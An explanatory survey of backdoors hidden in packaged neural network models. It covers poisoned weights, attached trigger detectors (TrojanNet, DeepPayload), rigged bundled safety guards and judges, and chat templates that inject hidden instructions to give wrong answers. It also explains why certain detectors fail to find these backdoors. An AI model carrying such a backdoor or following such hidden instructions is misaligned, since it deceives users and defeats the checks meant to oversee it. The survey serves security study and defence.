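# Supply-chain backdoors in neural network models distributed as packaged systems

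## What a packaged model contains and where a backdoor can sit

A neural network model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers learned from examples rather than from hand-written rules. Learning those numbers takes a lot of data and computing time, so many users download a model that someone else has trained, much as programmers download libraries. A backdoor in such a model is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input meets a condition the attacker chose. For example, a road sign classifier might identify every sign correctly except a stop sign with a yellow sticker on it.

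Researchers first demonstrated such backdoors in 2017. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that later research has dealt almost exclusively with the learned numbers. But users usually download a packaged model, which contains the numbers, a definition of the network that uses them, configuration files, some code, and sometimes a filter for bad requests or answers. Many of these packages come from a model hub, a public site where anyone can upload and download models. Hugging Face, one of the most popular hubs, held over 2.1 million models when Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined it for *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*.

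### From input to answer

A chat template is a small program shipped with a language model that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. The model was trained on text in which special markers show who is speaking, so the template adds those markers. In a worked example from NobodyWho, a project that builds software for running language models locally, the template places the user's message "Hi there!" between a marker that opens the user's turn and one that closes it, and does the same for the assistant's reply. Real templates also format tool descriptions, reasoning and images, and can run to hundreds of lines. They are usually written in Jinja2, a templating language with conditions and loops.

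A tokenizer then cuts the text into short pieces and replaces each piece with a number. For image models, code resizes the image and rescales its pixel values to fit the input the network expects. Microsoft's documentation gives a typical input of one image with three colour channels of 224 by 224 pixels each.

The prepared numbers enter the network, which consists of a computational graph and weights. The graph is the list of operations the computer runs and the connections between them. The weights are the numbers the network learned in training. The documentation of ONNX, a widely used model format, illustrates the division with a linear regression, which multiplies the input by some coefficients and then adds a constant. The multiplication and addition form the graph, and the coefficients and the constant are the weights. Large networks have the same two parts, with far more operations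 and weights. A different graph can produce a different answer from the same weights, so someone who edits the graph may not need to retrain anything.

The network's output is also numbers. A classifier produces one score per class, and a line of code picks the class with the highest score. A language model produces a score for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks a token, appends it and runs the network again until the reply is complete. The wrapper is all the software in the package that prepares the input or processes the output but isn't part of the network. The package may also include a bundled safety detector, a filter or classifier that the supplier ships openly with the model to reject bad inputs or outputs. The user sees a result only after these steps.

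Several parts of a packaged model can contain a backdoor that activates only under a condition the attacker chooses. The prompt template can add an instruction to the request when a certain phrase occurs. The computation graph can contain an extra branch, and the weights can encode a response to a pattern that honest training would not produce. Code that runs after the network can replace the answer, and a safety detector can pass content it should block. The user sees only the final answer and cannot tell from it which part altered it.

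### What the file formats can carry

*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) notes that, in model sharing generally, recipients load model files through a software framework and seldom read them as source code. The possible effects of loading a file depend on its format.

| Format | Weights | Graph or network definition | Chat template | Code that can run on loading |
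|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle-based files | yes | yes, if the file holds a whole model object | no standard place | yes |
| safetensors | yes | no | no, it comes in a separate file | no |
| ONNX | yes | yes | no standard place | none in the standard operations; custom ones need outside libraries |
| GGUF | yes | no, only the name and dimensions of a known architecture | yes | none by design; the template runs later, with each request |

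Pickle is Python's general method for saving objects, and PyTorch, one of the main frameworks, uses it by default. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page warns that loading a pickle file can execute arbitrary code. PyTorch has a restricted mode that accepts only weights and simple values, but the user must then get the network definition from another source and trust that source too.

*PickleBall* (2025) reports that Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 to remove the danger in pickle. A safetensors file contains a short header describing the arrays of numbers, followed by the numbers. The format is now the default on Hugging Face's hub, according to *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). It stops the file from running code, but does not affect what the weights do once a network uses them.

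An ONNX file contains a model's computation graph and its weights, so that different frameworks can run the same model. The specification also lets developers add operations beyond the standard set.

GGUF, introduced in August 2023, is a single-file format designed for fast loading and used mostly for language models. The ggml project's specification for it provides for weights, a tokenizer, settings and a Jinja template, but lists an embedded computational graph only as a future extension. For now, the program that runs the file supplies the graph. An attacker who can edit only the GGUF file is therefore limited to those four components.

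Some formats do not fit neatly into these categories. Keras, another framework, describes a network in JSON data, but that data can contain compiled Python code unless a safety setting blocks it.

### Backdoor, trigger and payload

Code that runs when a model is loaded is dangerous, but it is ordinary malware. Digregorio and colleagues describe the attacker's aim as running arbitrary code on the victim's machine, with the host system as the target rather than the model's functionality. Such code can steal a password even if the model is never used. A backdoor, by contrast, may change only the model's answers and have no effect on the host system.

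Chat templates show the difference because both problems have occurred in them. In 2024 a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a program for running GGUF models, allowed a malicious template to execute code on the host. The developers fixed it by restricting what templates can do. A template that only inserts hidden instructions uses permitted features, so a fully patched system remains exposed to it, as Fogel and colleagues point out. Malware can also plant a backdoor. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack in which malicious software finds a network's weights in memory and alters them there.

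The input feature that activates a backdoor is the trigger, and what the backdoor then does is the payload. Li and colleagues put this in a formula. Let F be an honest model, G its backdoored version and R the output the attacker wants. Then

G(x) = F(x) if the input x does not carry the trigger, and G(x) = R if it does.

A mask m and a pattern p can describe a trigger in an image. The mask is 1 at the pixels to overwrite and 0 elsewhere, and the pattern supplies the new pixels. The triggered version of an image x is (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p, where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. A sticker on a stop sign fits this description, but a colour filter over the whole picture or a phrase in a request to a language model does not.

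The formula is an ideal, since a real backdoored model differs a little from the honest one even on ordinary inputs. Two measurements show how close an attacker has come to that ideal. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload occurs. For example, suppose a digit classifier is tested on 1,000 images, 100 of each digit. The honest model gets 950 right and the backdoored one 948, so clean accuracy falls from 95.0% to 94.8%. The trigger, which should make the model classify every digit as a 7, is then added to the 900 images that are not sevens. If 882 are classified as 7, the attack success rate is 98%. The real sevens are excluded, as Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) specify in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, because most of them would be classified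 as 7 even without the trigger and would inflate the rate.

A recipient with labelled test data can quickly measure clean accuracy, but measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger, which the attacker has no reason to disclose.

### BadNets and training on poisoned data

The method against which researchers still compare others comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They began with a design they could not use. In it, one network classifies the input, a second looks for the trigger, and a final layer overrides the first network's answer if the second finds it. But they were imagining a customer who specifies the architecture and pays someone else to train it. That customer gets back only weights, and would notice an extra network. So the attacker has to make the prescribed network do both jobs. (The supplier of a packaged model, who ships the architecture as well,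 is free of this constraint.)

One attack poisoned the training data. The attacker picked a random fraction of the training images, added copies containing the trigger, labelled those copies with the output they wanted, and retrained the network. A network that minimises its errors on the enlarged set has to learn the trigger along with the task.

Gu and colleagues put a backdoor in a network that reads handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the corner of the image as the trigger. They tried all 90 ways of making the network misread one digit as another. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network without the backdoor, and the backdoored network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images. In a harder version, where every digit was to be read as the next one up, the attack still worked more than 99% of the time.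 Poisoned images making up 10% of the training set were enough. Later attacks used far fewer. Li and colleagues cite one on face recognition that needed about 50 poisoned samples among 600,000 when the trigger was a pattern such as a pair of glasses.

The road-sign test was more realistic. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, and the payload made the model label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

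| Trigger | Clean accuracy (honest network: 90.0%) | Stop signs labelled as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

With the bomb backdoor, clean accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, a larger drop than the average and one a careful customer might notice. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

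The backdoor survived in a weaker form when the last layers were retrained to recognise Swedish signs. The trigger no longer produced a chosen label, but it cut accuracy to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% on the same triggered images for a network retrained from a clean model. The 25% loss that the paper highlights comes from a strengthened version, in which the attacker multiplied the input weights of the trigger-sensitive neurons by 20. That version scored 45.1% on triggered signs, but its accuracy on clean signs fell from 74.9% to 68.3%.

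### Who can change what

The original developer of a model can alter everything: training data, architecture, weights, template, code and detectors. The developer is also the only attacker against whom comparing the model with the original is useless, because no clean original exists.

*BadNets* describes an outsourced trainer who controls the data, the labels and the training procedure, and can even set weights by hand, but must return a model that fits the customer's architecture and passes the customer's accuracy test. Someone who only contributes training data has even less power, because they can't control how the model is trained.

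Re-uploaders take a finished model, change it and publish the result. A malicious re-upload can easily blend in, because large developers typically release full-precision weights and leave volunteers to make the quantized versions that many people run, whose weights are rounded to fewer bits to save memory. In April 2026 Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face, in about 180,000 repositories. They write a package as (θ, T), where θ is the weights and T is the template. Their attacker publishes (θ, T′), changing only the template, and needs no training data or access to the victim's machine. A re-uploader can also edit the weights, or briefly retrain the model on poisoned examples.

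Users may not notice when a model has been substituted. In 2017 Gu and colleagues looked at the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of trained models, and found one model that did not match its published hash, the short fingerprint that should identify a file. The model had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. The author had probably updated the model and forgotten to update the hash. Another 22 entries listed no hash.

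A malicious author of a conversion tool can tamper with many models at once. By 2017, scripts could convert Caffe models to six other frameworks, and a malicious script could change the graph or weights of every model it converted. Since conversion changes the file anyway, a simple comparison with the original would not expose the tampering. An attacker can also hijack a trusted converter. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that HiddenLayer, a security startup, found a way to impersonate the bot that converts models to safetensors on Hugging Face, and so to propose changes to any repository whose maintainers trusted the bot. Li and colleagues describe a similar attack through training libraries, in which altered library code creates poisoned examples during training, so that victims plant the backdoor themselves, using their own machines and data.

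### What the recipient can see

A recipient who gets an executable or network access can only send inputs and look at outputs, so any audit they do is a black-box audit. They can do a white-box audit if they get a file with readable weights, graph and code. Access can also differ between parts of a package. For example, a package may have open weights and a compiled safety detector, so the detector is a black box even though the rest of the model is readable.

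The possible tests depend on whether the tester can access the model's internals. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classifies 17 defences by what each one requires. The only one that works with black-box access screens individual inputs for a trigger. All five methods that judge whether a model as a whole contains a backdoor require access to its internals and some clean data.

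Being able to inspect a packaged model helps more with some components than with others. A chat template is text, so a patient reader can follow every condition in it. The weights can be printed out, but nobody can work out what a large network does by reading the numbers. Full source code and training data, which give the recipient the most access, are therefore useful even when the weights are already open, because the recipient can search the data for mislabelled examples or retrain the model and compare the two. Most open-weight models come without their training data, so their users have an intermediate level of access. They can open the weights file but have no record of how the weights were produced.

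## Detectors shipped with the model, hidden and advertised

A supplier who ships the architecture along with the weights can leave a clean model unchanged and attach a trigger detector, a hidden component that recognises the trigger and overrides the model's output. Gu and colleagues had to give up this design, which used a second network as the detector. The supplier can also put a backdoor in the safety detector bundled with the model.

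### The switch formula

Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, write a model with an attached trigger detector as

y = g(x)h(x) + f(x)(1 − h(x)), with h(x) between 0 and 1.

In this formula, x is the input, y is what the user gets, and f(x) is the honest model's answer, usually a list of probabilities with one entry per class. The trigger detector h(x) is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent, and g supplies the payload. The first term disappears when h(x) = 0, so the user gets f(x), and the second disappears when h(x) = 1, so the user gets g(x).

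Tang and colleagues point out that data poisoning produces the same structure without anyone building it explicitly. A network trained on poisoned examples has to learn some version of h and g, but it mixes them into the weights it also uses for its proper task. Keeping h and g separate from f is much more convenient for the attacker, who needs no training data for f, never has to retrain it, and can attach the same h and g to a different model.

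It also makes the backdoor's performance easy to predict. If the switch is all-or-nothing, performance depends on how well h recognises the trigger. If h fires by mistake on 1 clean input in 200, clean accuracy falls by at most half a percentage point, because f still answers all the others. If h recognises 90% of triggered inputs, the attack success rate is 90%, plus any inputs h misses for which f gives the attacker's answer anyway.

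### TrojanNet

Tang and colleagues built a trigger detector of this kind and named it TrojanNet ("trojan" is another word for a backdoor). Its triggers are 4-by-4-pixel squares that look like a scrap of a QR code. Each square has exactly 5 dark pixels and 11 bright ones, which allows 4,368 different patterns. Each pattern can stand for a different target class, so one small module can hold thousands of backdoors.

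The module reads 16 pixel values from one fixed place in the image and passes them through four layers of eight neurons, which are the 32 neurons the paper counts. The output layer adds one neuron per trigger pattern, and the attacker deletes those not needed for the target model. A version with 1,000 outputs has about 9,400 parameters. VGG16, a widely used image classifier, has 138 million, so the module adds about 0.01%, the figure Tang and colleagues give.

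A network trained only on the 4,368 triggers would also respond to every patch of sky or skin. So the training set also included other 4-by-4 patterns and random patches cut from photographs, for which the correct output was all zeros. The proportion of this noise rose during training. The finished module recognised every trigger. On random patches from five test sets, all its outputs were below 0.0001 at least 99.85% of the time.

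TrojanNet does the work of both h and g, since its output is all zeros for a clean image and has a 1 in the target position for a triggered one. A merge layer blends this with the original model's output:

y = softmax((α·y_trojan + (1 − α)·y_original)/τ)

The weight α sets how much TrojanNet's output counts relative to the original model's. It must be above 0.5 so that a confident TrojanNet prediction overrides the original model's, even when the original model is completely certain. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The temperature τ controls how far apart those probabilities are. Tang and colleagues used α = 0.7 and τ = 0.1.

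For example, suppose the original network has two classes and does the same calculation for an image with or without the trigger, giving (0.9, 0.1). If the image is clean, TrojanNet contributes (0, 0). The combined scores are 0.3 × 0.9/0.1 = 2.7 and 0.3 × 0.1/0.1 = 0.3, which softmax turns into about (0.92, 0.08). If the image carries the trigger for class two, TrojanNet contributes (0, 1), which adds 0.7/0.1 = 7 to the second score. The scores are then 2.7 and 7.3, which softmax turns into about (0.01, 0.99).

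The merge layer keeps the order of the classes, so it doesn't affect clean accuracy, but it does change the probabilities. The change is too small to notice in the example but noticeable with 1,000 classes. If the original model gives one class a probability of 1, that class scores 3 and the other 999 score 0, so the merged probability of the top class is e³/(e³ + 999), or about 2%. A recipient who compared probabilities, and not just labels, with those of the honest model would immediately see that something was wrong. Other settings would distort the probabilities less, so normal-looking probabilities don't rule out a backdoor.

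Tang and colleagues compared TrojanNet with a BadNets attack that poisoned 20% of the training data. BadNets had one target class in each test, while TrojanNet had a trigger for every class.

| Task | Classes | Honest accuracy | BadNets: accuracy lost | BadNets: attack success | TrojanNet: accuracy lost | TrojanNet: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 43 | 97.0% | 0.3 points | 97.4% | 0.0 points | 100% |
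| Faces from YouTube | 1,283 | 98.2% | 0.6 points | 97.2% | 0.0 points | 100% |
| Faces of public figures | 83 | 87.9% | 3.4 points | 98.4% | 0.1 points | 100% |
| ImageNet objects | 1,000 | 93.7% | not run | not run | 0.1 points | 100% |

The TrojanNet researchers did not test BadNets on ImageNet because retraining would have taken too long. When poisoning targeted eight classes instead of one, its attack success rate fell to 52.3% on traffic signs and 57.1% on public figures. Adding each backdoor by poisoning took about a tenth of the original training time, which meant hours or days, while attaching TrojanNet took seconds.

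The 100% figures apply to triggers stamped onto image files in the right place. TrojanNet takes its input from one small square of the image, and its success rate drops sharply when the trigger is outside that square. BadNets had the same weakness in these tests. Tang and colleagues enlarged the usable area by adding a network that finds the trigger and passes it to TrojanNet, but this makes the hidden part bigger. The basic version is better suited to an attacker who can edit the image than to one who has to put a sticker in front of someone else's camera.

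### Why two detection methods missed it

Tang and colleagues then checked backdoored traffic-sign models with two existing detection methods. Neural Cleanse uses trigger inversion, an optimisation search for a small input change that forces one output. NeuronInspect maps the pixels that matter most for each output and looks for maps with unusual features. Both methods produce an anomaly score, and a score above 2 suggests a backdoor. Both detected BadNets and another attack that relies on retraining. TrojanNet's scores were close to those of a clean model, and the "trigger" that Neural Cleanse reconstructed for a backdoored class was as large as the ones for clean classes.

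The switch formula explains why. Both methods start from clean images and follow gradients, that is, they ask how the output would change if the pixels changed slightly. Differentiating the formula gives

y′ = h·g′ + (1 − h)·f′ + (g − f)·h′

where the dash means the slope with respect to the input. On a clean image h is 0, so the first term vanishes and the second is simply f′. Only the third could reveal anything, and it depends on h′, the slope of the trigger detector. Training on noise makes the detector flat as well as silent around ordinary images, so h′ is close to zero too. The backdoored model then has nearly the same output and the same slope as the honest one, and an optimiser that starts there has nothing to follow towards the trigger. Tang and colleagues observed this flattening in their experiments and did not prove that it must happen.

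The result covers only two detection methods, both of which rely on a model's outputs and gradients near clean data, so it does not show that the backdoor is undetectable in general. Both methods had full access to the network, but neither examined how its parts fit together.

Tang and colleagues also propose a detector that examines individual neurons. Starting from a blank image, it searches for the smallest pattern that strongly activates a given neuron by minimising γ|x| − |n(x)|², where n(x) is the neuron's activation, |x| is the total size of the pattern, and γ sets the weight given to size. An ordinary neuron should need a fairly large pattern, whereas a neuron that serves a 4-by-4 trigger should need only a tiny one. The search avoids the flat gradient at the output because it works on the hidden neuron directly. The evidence is thin, however. They show a pattern for one TrojanNet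 neuron, and the pattern correctly marks the trigger's position, but they leave the rest to future work and report no detection rate or false-alarm count.

### DeepPayload

Li, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *DeepPayload*, attached trigger detectors to models that developers had already compiled for phone apps. Poisoning is hardly possible at that stage, because compilation freezes the weights and the training data is stored elsewhere. The attack decompiles the file into a computational graph and adds a second path from the input to the output. On that path, a small network detects the trigger, and a conditional module outputs a fixed answer if the trigger is present and the original answer otherwise. The attacker then recompiles the graph and replaces the original file, without needing to know what the model is for.

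The conditional module has to imitate an if/else statement, which ordinary networks don't have. They run every operation on every input, and training them requires useful gradients, which a hard choice doesn't provide. The attacker can ignore the gradient requirement because the model is already trained. The module converts the trigger detector's score into a mask m, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not, and calculates m·a + (1 − m)·b, where a is the attacker's answer and b is the model's. This is the switch formula with h rounded to 0 or 1. A rounded switch is flat on both sides of its threshold, so it should help a gradient search no more than TrojanNet does. Li, Hua and colleagues did not test this, because evading detection was not their aim.

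They wanted triggers that would work on camera at any position, size and angle. They took five photographs of each trigger object and pasted them into thousands of ImageNet pictures, varying the size, shape and brightness. They pasted other images into further copies as decoys. The trained network has 30,625 parameters and responds to the strongest local match anywhere in the image, so a trigger that fills only a small part of the view can still set it off.

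To test it, 30 people each took 12 photos, which covered indoor scenes, outdoor scenes and faces. Three quarters of the photos contained a trigger object that the participants had prepared.

| Trigger object | Triggered photos recognised | Share of alarms that were correct | Accuracy over all photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert icon on a phone screen | 89.3% | 97.4% | 93.5% |
| Handwritten letter | 58.1% | 98.0% | 78.5% |
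| Face mask | 73.2% | 85.7% | 81.0% |

The 93.5% trigger rate in the paper's abstract is the detector's accuracy over photos with and without the icon. The attack success rate in the usual sense is 89.3% for the icon and much lower for the other two objects. Failed attempts may not matter much to an attacker who can hold the object closer or try again.

The cost to the host model was small. Li, Hua and colleagues attached the icon detector to five well-known image classifiers, which took between 29 and 192 milliseconds per image. The added delay was under 2 milliseconds in every case. On 2,000 ImageNet pictures accuracy fell by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points, because the detector sometimes saw a trigger that wasn't there. They also report that the altered models agreed with the originals more than 98% of the time. (Three of the five lost more accuracy than their agreement figures leave room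 for, so the paper's measure of agreement is probably not a simple count of matching labels.)

The researchers then collected 43,507 Android apps from Google Play and found 116 that contained a model in one of two common formats. An automated tool replaced the model in each, and 54 of the apps still ran normally, including a payment app with more than 100 million downloads. Of the 62 that failed, 34 refuse to run after being repackaged. The other 28 used file formats, input types or data types that the tool couldn't handle, which a more determined attacker could fix. The count of 54 shows only that these apps accept a substituted model, not that the researchers tried a trigger on each one.

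The researchers demonstrated the effect in three apps. One identifies banknotes for blind users, and it read a 20-euro note with a handwritten trigger as 500 Hungarian forints. Another logs people in by their faces. Its payload was the numerical description of the owner's face, so anyone holding up the trigger passed as the owner. The researchers also submitted the altered apps to VirusTotal, which runs many antivirus programs on a file, and none of the programs reported a problem. Antivirus programs mostly examine code, and the attack had not changed the apps' code.

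### What both methods leave in the graph

A trigger detector is hard to find by testing a model but easy to find by inspecting its computation graph. TrojanNet adds an operation that cuts a 4-by-4 square out of the input, a tiny network that receives only that square, and a merge layer just before the final output. DeepPayload adds a resizing step, a small image network, the arithmetic for the mask and a constant that contains the attacker's chosen output. A branch that bypasses the whole model between the raw input and the final output needs an explanation, although parallel branches are common in clean networks. Comparing the graph with the published architecture will also reveal the extra operations, even if the recipient doesn't know what they do.

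Li, Hua and colleagues recommend scanning models for unusual structures and checking a file's signature each time an app loads it. Neither helps a recipient who can only access the model over a network, or who has nothing trustworthy to compare it with. An attacker can also build the backdoor into the design of the neural network's layers, where it is harder to distinguish from legitimate parts.

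### A detector from the same supplier

The trigger detector works only if nobody knows it is there, whereas suppliers advertise a bundled safety detector. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes the industry's growing use of separate guard models to check text and images before they reach the main model. Other guards check the main model's output. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) writes this output check as y′ = G(M(x)), where M is the model and G is the guard, and treats the two as separate in order to measure the guard by itself. That separation makes sense for ordinary mistakes but gives false reassurance when the same supplier controls both.

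Let f be a classifier and d a detector that either accepts or rejects an input. The user acts on f(x) only if d accepts x. Suppose that f has a backdoor and that 1 in 100 inputs carries the trigger. An independent detector accepts 95% of clean inputs and 10% of triggered ones. After it has accepted an input, the chance that the input carries the trigger is

0.01 × 0.10 / (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.95), or about 0.1%.

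The acceptance has cut the risk to roughly a tenth. Now suppose the supplier built d to accept every triggered input. The chance after an acceptance is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.95), or about 1.05%.

The risk was 1% before the detector ran, so its verdict gives the user no reassurance. A recipient who thinks d is equally likely to be honest or rigged should expect it to accept 55% of triggered inputs, which puts the remaining risk at about 0.6%. The value of the verdict therefore depends on how much the recipient trusts the supplier, although the detector was supposed to replace that trust.

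The detector d's acceptance of an input is evidence that the model f is reliable on that input only if d would probably have rejected it had f been unreliable. A supplier who knows the trigger can make sure that d accepts inputs containing it. Even with an honest supplier, f and d can fail on the same inputs if someone else poisoned data used to build both.

Testing d won't expose this. A rigged detector follows the same formula as before, with "accept" as the payload:

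d(x) = accept if x carries the trigger, and d₀(x) if it does not,

where d₀ is an honest detector. Suppose the recipient tries it on 1,000 bad inputs and 9,000 good ones. If d₀ would catch 950 of the bad ones and wrongly reject 90 of the good ones, d will do exactly the same, because none of the 10,000 contains the trigger. Ten times as many test inputs would measure those rates more precisely and be just as blind to the backdoor. The measure that Kuamr and colleagues call residual risk, the probability that a guard accepts harmful content, has the same limitation. It is an average over the harmful examples someone thought to collect.

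A bundled detector still has some value. It can stop ordinary harmful requests, most of which have nothing to do with a backdoor. To rig it, an attacker has to alter another part of the system, which the recipient can inspect. If a re-uploader changed only f, the original d has not been tampered with, but it may still miss the backdoor. A guard that looks for violent or illegal content is not designed to flag a stop sign with a yellow sticker. A detector obtained elsewhere avoids the problem of a shared supplier, though it may miss the same triggers.

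### Experiments on backdoored detectors

Several groups have shown that safety detectors can hold backdoors like any other network. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned 10% of the training data of a small guard model from the Llama family, which labels prompts as safe or unsafe. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts was 92.7% both before and after the poisoning. With the trigger present, the rate at which it answered "safe", as the attacker wanted, rose from 45.0% to 82.9% (the abstract gives 89%). The starting rate looks too high for a guard that is right 93% of the time, but it may include prompts that really were safe. Tong and colleagues explain that the success rate in their other experiments counts the wanted answer even when it is correct. If they did the same here, the increase of 38 points measures the backdoor better than the final rate does.

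Llama Guard 4, a larger safety classifier from Meta with 12 billion parameters, did no better. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that, with 1% of its training data poisoned, it let through up to 96% of harmful queries that contained a trigger. Their attacker was an outsider who could influence only a small part of the training data and could not choose the labels, which is far less control than a supplier has.

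Backdoored detectors can also reject harmless inputs. At the same 1% poisoning rate, Huang and colleagues made the guard reject up to 100% of harmless questions written in a particular format, while it handled most other formats normally. To the user, this looks like an annoying fault. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* raises the possibility that repeated false alarms will lead users to switch the guard off, leaving the main model unprotected.

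Good test results may even lead recipients to choose the backdoored model. In *Hidden Risks of Jev*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied models that make decisions for other software, such as which team should handle a complaint or whether a payment needs a fraud check. They put a backdoor in NanoJev, a small open model of this type, by poisoning 5% or 10% of the records they used to adapt it to customer support. The payload sent complaints to the billing team regardless of their subject.

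Before this training, NanoJev got 84.0% of clean test cases right, compared with between 90.4% and 94.0% for the backdoored versions. The backdoored versions sent between 76.1% and 100% of triggered complaints to billing, while the original sent 2.0%. Wang and colleagues attribute the better accuracy to the extra training on the task, and a model without a backdoor would presumably improve too with the same training. But a recipient using test results to choose between the general model and the specialised one would pick the one with the backdoor. The experiment used only 200 test cases, 75 of them about routing complaints, and did not involve a safety decision. However, the researchers' example of what could go wrong is a fraud filter, which is the same kind of classifier.

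### When the model and the detector are one network

Some safety detectors use the classifier's own output instead of a separate network. An out-of-distribution detector is meant to flag inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as an unfamiliar object on the road. A common method treats an input as unfamiliar if the classifier's highest class probability is low. The classifier f and the detector d then share every weight, so d is not an independent check on f.

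*Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods* (Taghavi and Mirzaei, 2024) presents BATOD, an attack on this arrangement. Its triggers are faint pixel changes. Some raise the network's confidence on unfamiliar images so that it accepts them. Others lower its confidence on familiar images so that it rejects them, ideally without changing the predicted class. The attacker can see and alter 10% of the training data. That data contains no unfamiliar images, so the attacker makes substitutes by heavily distorting familiar ones.

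They measured the result by the area under the curve, or AUC. For this kind of detector, it is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%.

| Images | AUC without triggers | AUC with BATOD triggers | AUC with BadNets triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| City streets | 84.1% | 2.3% | 55.3% |
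| Faces of public figures | 97.9% | 2.7% | 52.2% |
| Brain scans | 95.3% | 1.9% | 50.8% |

The first column of percentages is for the BATOD network. An AUC near 2% is much worse than guessing, because the detector ranks nearly every pair the wrong way round. A BadNets backdoor only lowers the AUC to about chance. Taghavi and Mirzaei attribute the difference to conventional backdoors moving the boundaries between known classes, while BATOD moves the boundary between the known and the unknown. On street images without triggers, the BATOD network had a higher AUC than networks with any of nine other backdoors they tried, so an ordinary test would have ranked it best of the ten. None of seven methods for removing backdoors raised its AUC with triggers above 15.8%.

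These figures come from tests that used both kinds of trigger at once, making familiar images look strange and unfamiliar ones look normal. An attacker trying to get past the detector needs only the second effect. For that case, the paper reports a triggered AUC of 19.8% in one comparison on the street images and 2.5% in another. Either would make the detector useless against triggered inputs, but the discrepancy leaves the size of the effect uncertain.

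### Two compromised models working together

Tong and colleagues also ran an experiment in which one attacker controls both a model and its judge, a second language model that grades the first one's answers from 1 to 5. They trained the first model to include the trigger in everything it wrote and the judge to give top marks whenever it saw the trigger, so the user didn't have to do anything to activate the backdoor.

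On 80 test questions, the compromised judge's average mark rose from 1.5 to 4.9, and the share of answers with top marks rose from zero to 93.8%. GPT-4o-mini, a judge the attacker did not control, gave the answers an average of 1.6. Only this outside judge's marks reflected how poor the answers were, much as one would expect from the argument about dependent detectors. Checking the compromised judge on normal answers would not have exposed the attack, because its marks matched GPT-4o-mini's 42.5% of the time before the attack and 45.0% afterwards.

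The attacker's access made a large difference. The 4.9 came from an attacker who, like a supplier, could choose which training examples to alter and what marks to give them. An attacker who could only plant text and hope it ended up in the judge's training data raised the average from 1.3 to 2.3. An attacker with full control who poisoned 1% of the data instead of 10% still got top marks for 81.2% of the answers.

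This judge graded quality, and the guard in the same paper was poisoned alone. None of these experiments puts one trigger into both a model and a separate safety detector shipped with it. Results for the two parts still limit how often such a combined attack could succeed. Suppose a trigger makes the model f give the attacker's answer 98% of the time and makes the detector d accept the input 83% of the time. However the failures overlap, the attack gets through on between 81% and 83% of triggered inputs. It remains untested whether one trigger can reach such rates in both parts while each still does well on ordinary inputs.

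## Backdoors in templates, configuration and code around the model

A recipient can confirm that a model's weights match the official release, number for number, and still have a backdoored package. If A is the software that prepares the input, F is the network and B is the software that processes the output, the user gets

y = B(F(A(x)))

An attacker who changes A or B, the components around the network F, can change the output y on chosen inputs without modifying F. This requires no retraining. For text, it also requires no second network to recognise the trigger, because ordinary code can detect a phrase every time it appears in a message.

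### A condition in the chat template

The chat template is part of A. In the attack that Fogel and colleagues describe, a re-uploader keeps the weights and replaces the template T with T′. Let m be the conversation and T(m) the text that the honest template makes from it. Then

T′(m) = hidden instruction + T(m), if the user's latest message contains the trigger phrase, and T′(m) = T(m) if it does not.

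The altered template inserts the attacker's hidden instruction into the system prompt, the opening text where an application's operator normally tells the model how to behave. The attacker's instruction comes before the operator's own. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority over anything users write, so the model follows the hidden instruction like any other system instruction. The change adds fewer than ten lines to a template that may be hundreds of lines long.

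Both templates produce the same text when the trigger phrase is absent, so the model behaves exactly as it did before. A backdoor in the weights, by contrast, always changes the model's behaviour at least slightly. When the phrase is present, the instruction always reaches the model, so the attack success rate depends only on whether the model follows it. The attacker can choose a phrase that the intended victims will type anyway, such as a polite request for precision or for references. One template can hold several triggers, each with its own payload.

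A filter on user input checks the message before the template adds the instruction, so it lets an ordinary question through. To catch the instruction, a filter would have to check the finished text just before it enters the model, and even there the instruction appears only in triggered conversations. A filter on the output might block some payloads, such as a link to a known malicious site, but it is unlikely to detect a wrong date.

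### Eighteen models and four engines

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions under each of four conditions: with the honest or the altered template, and with or without the trigger phrase. This design separates the effect of the backdoor from any effect of the phrase itself. The hidden instruction was to give plausible but incorrect answers.

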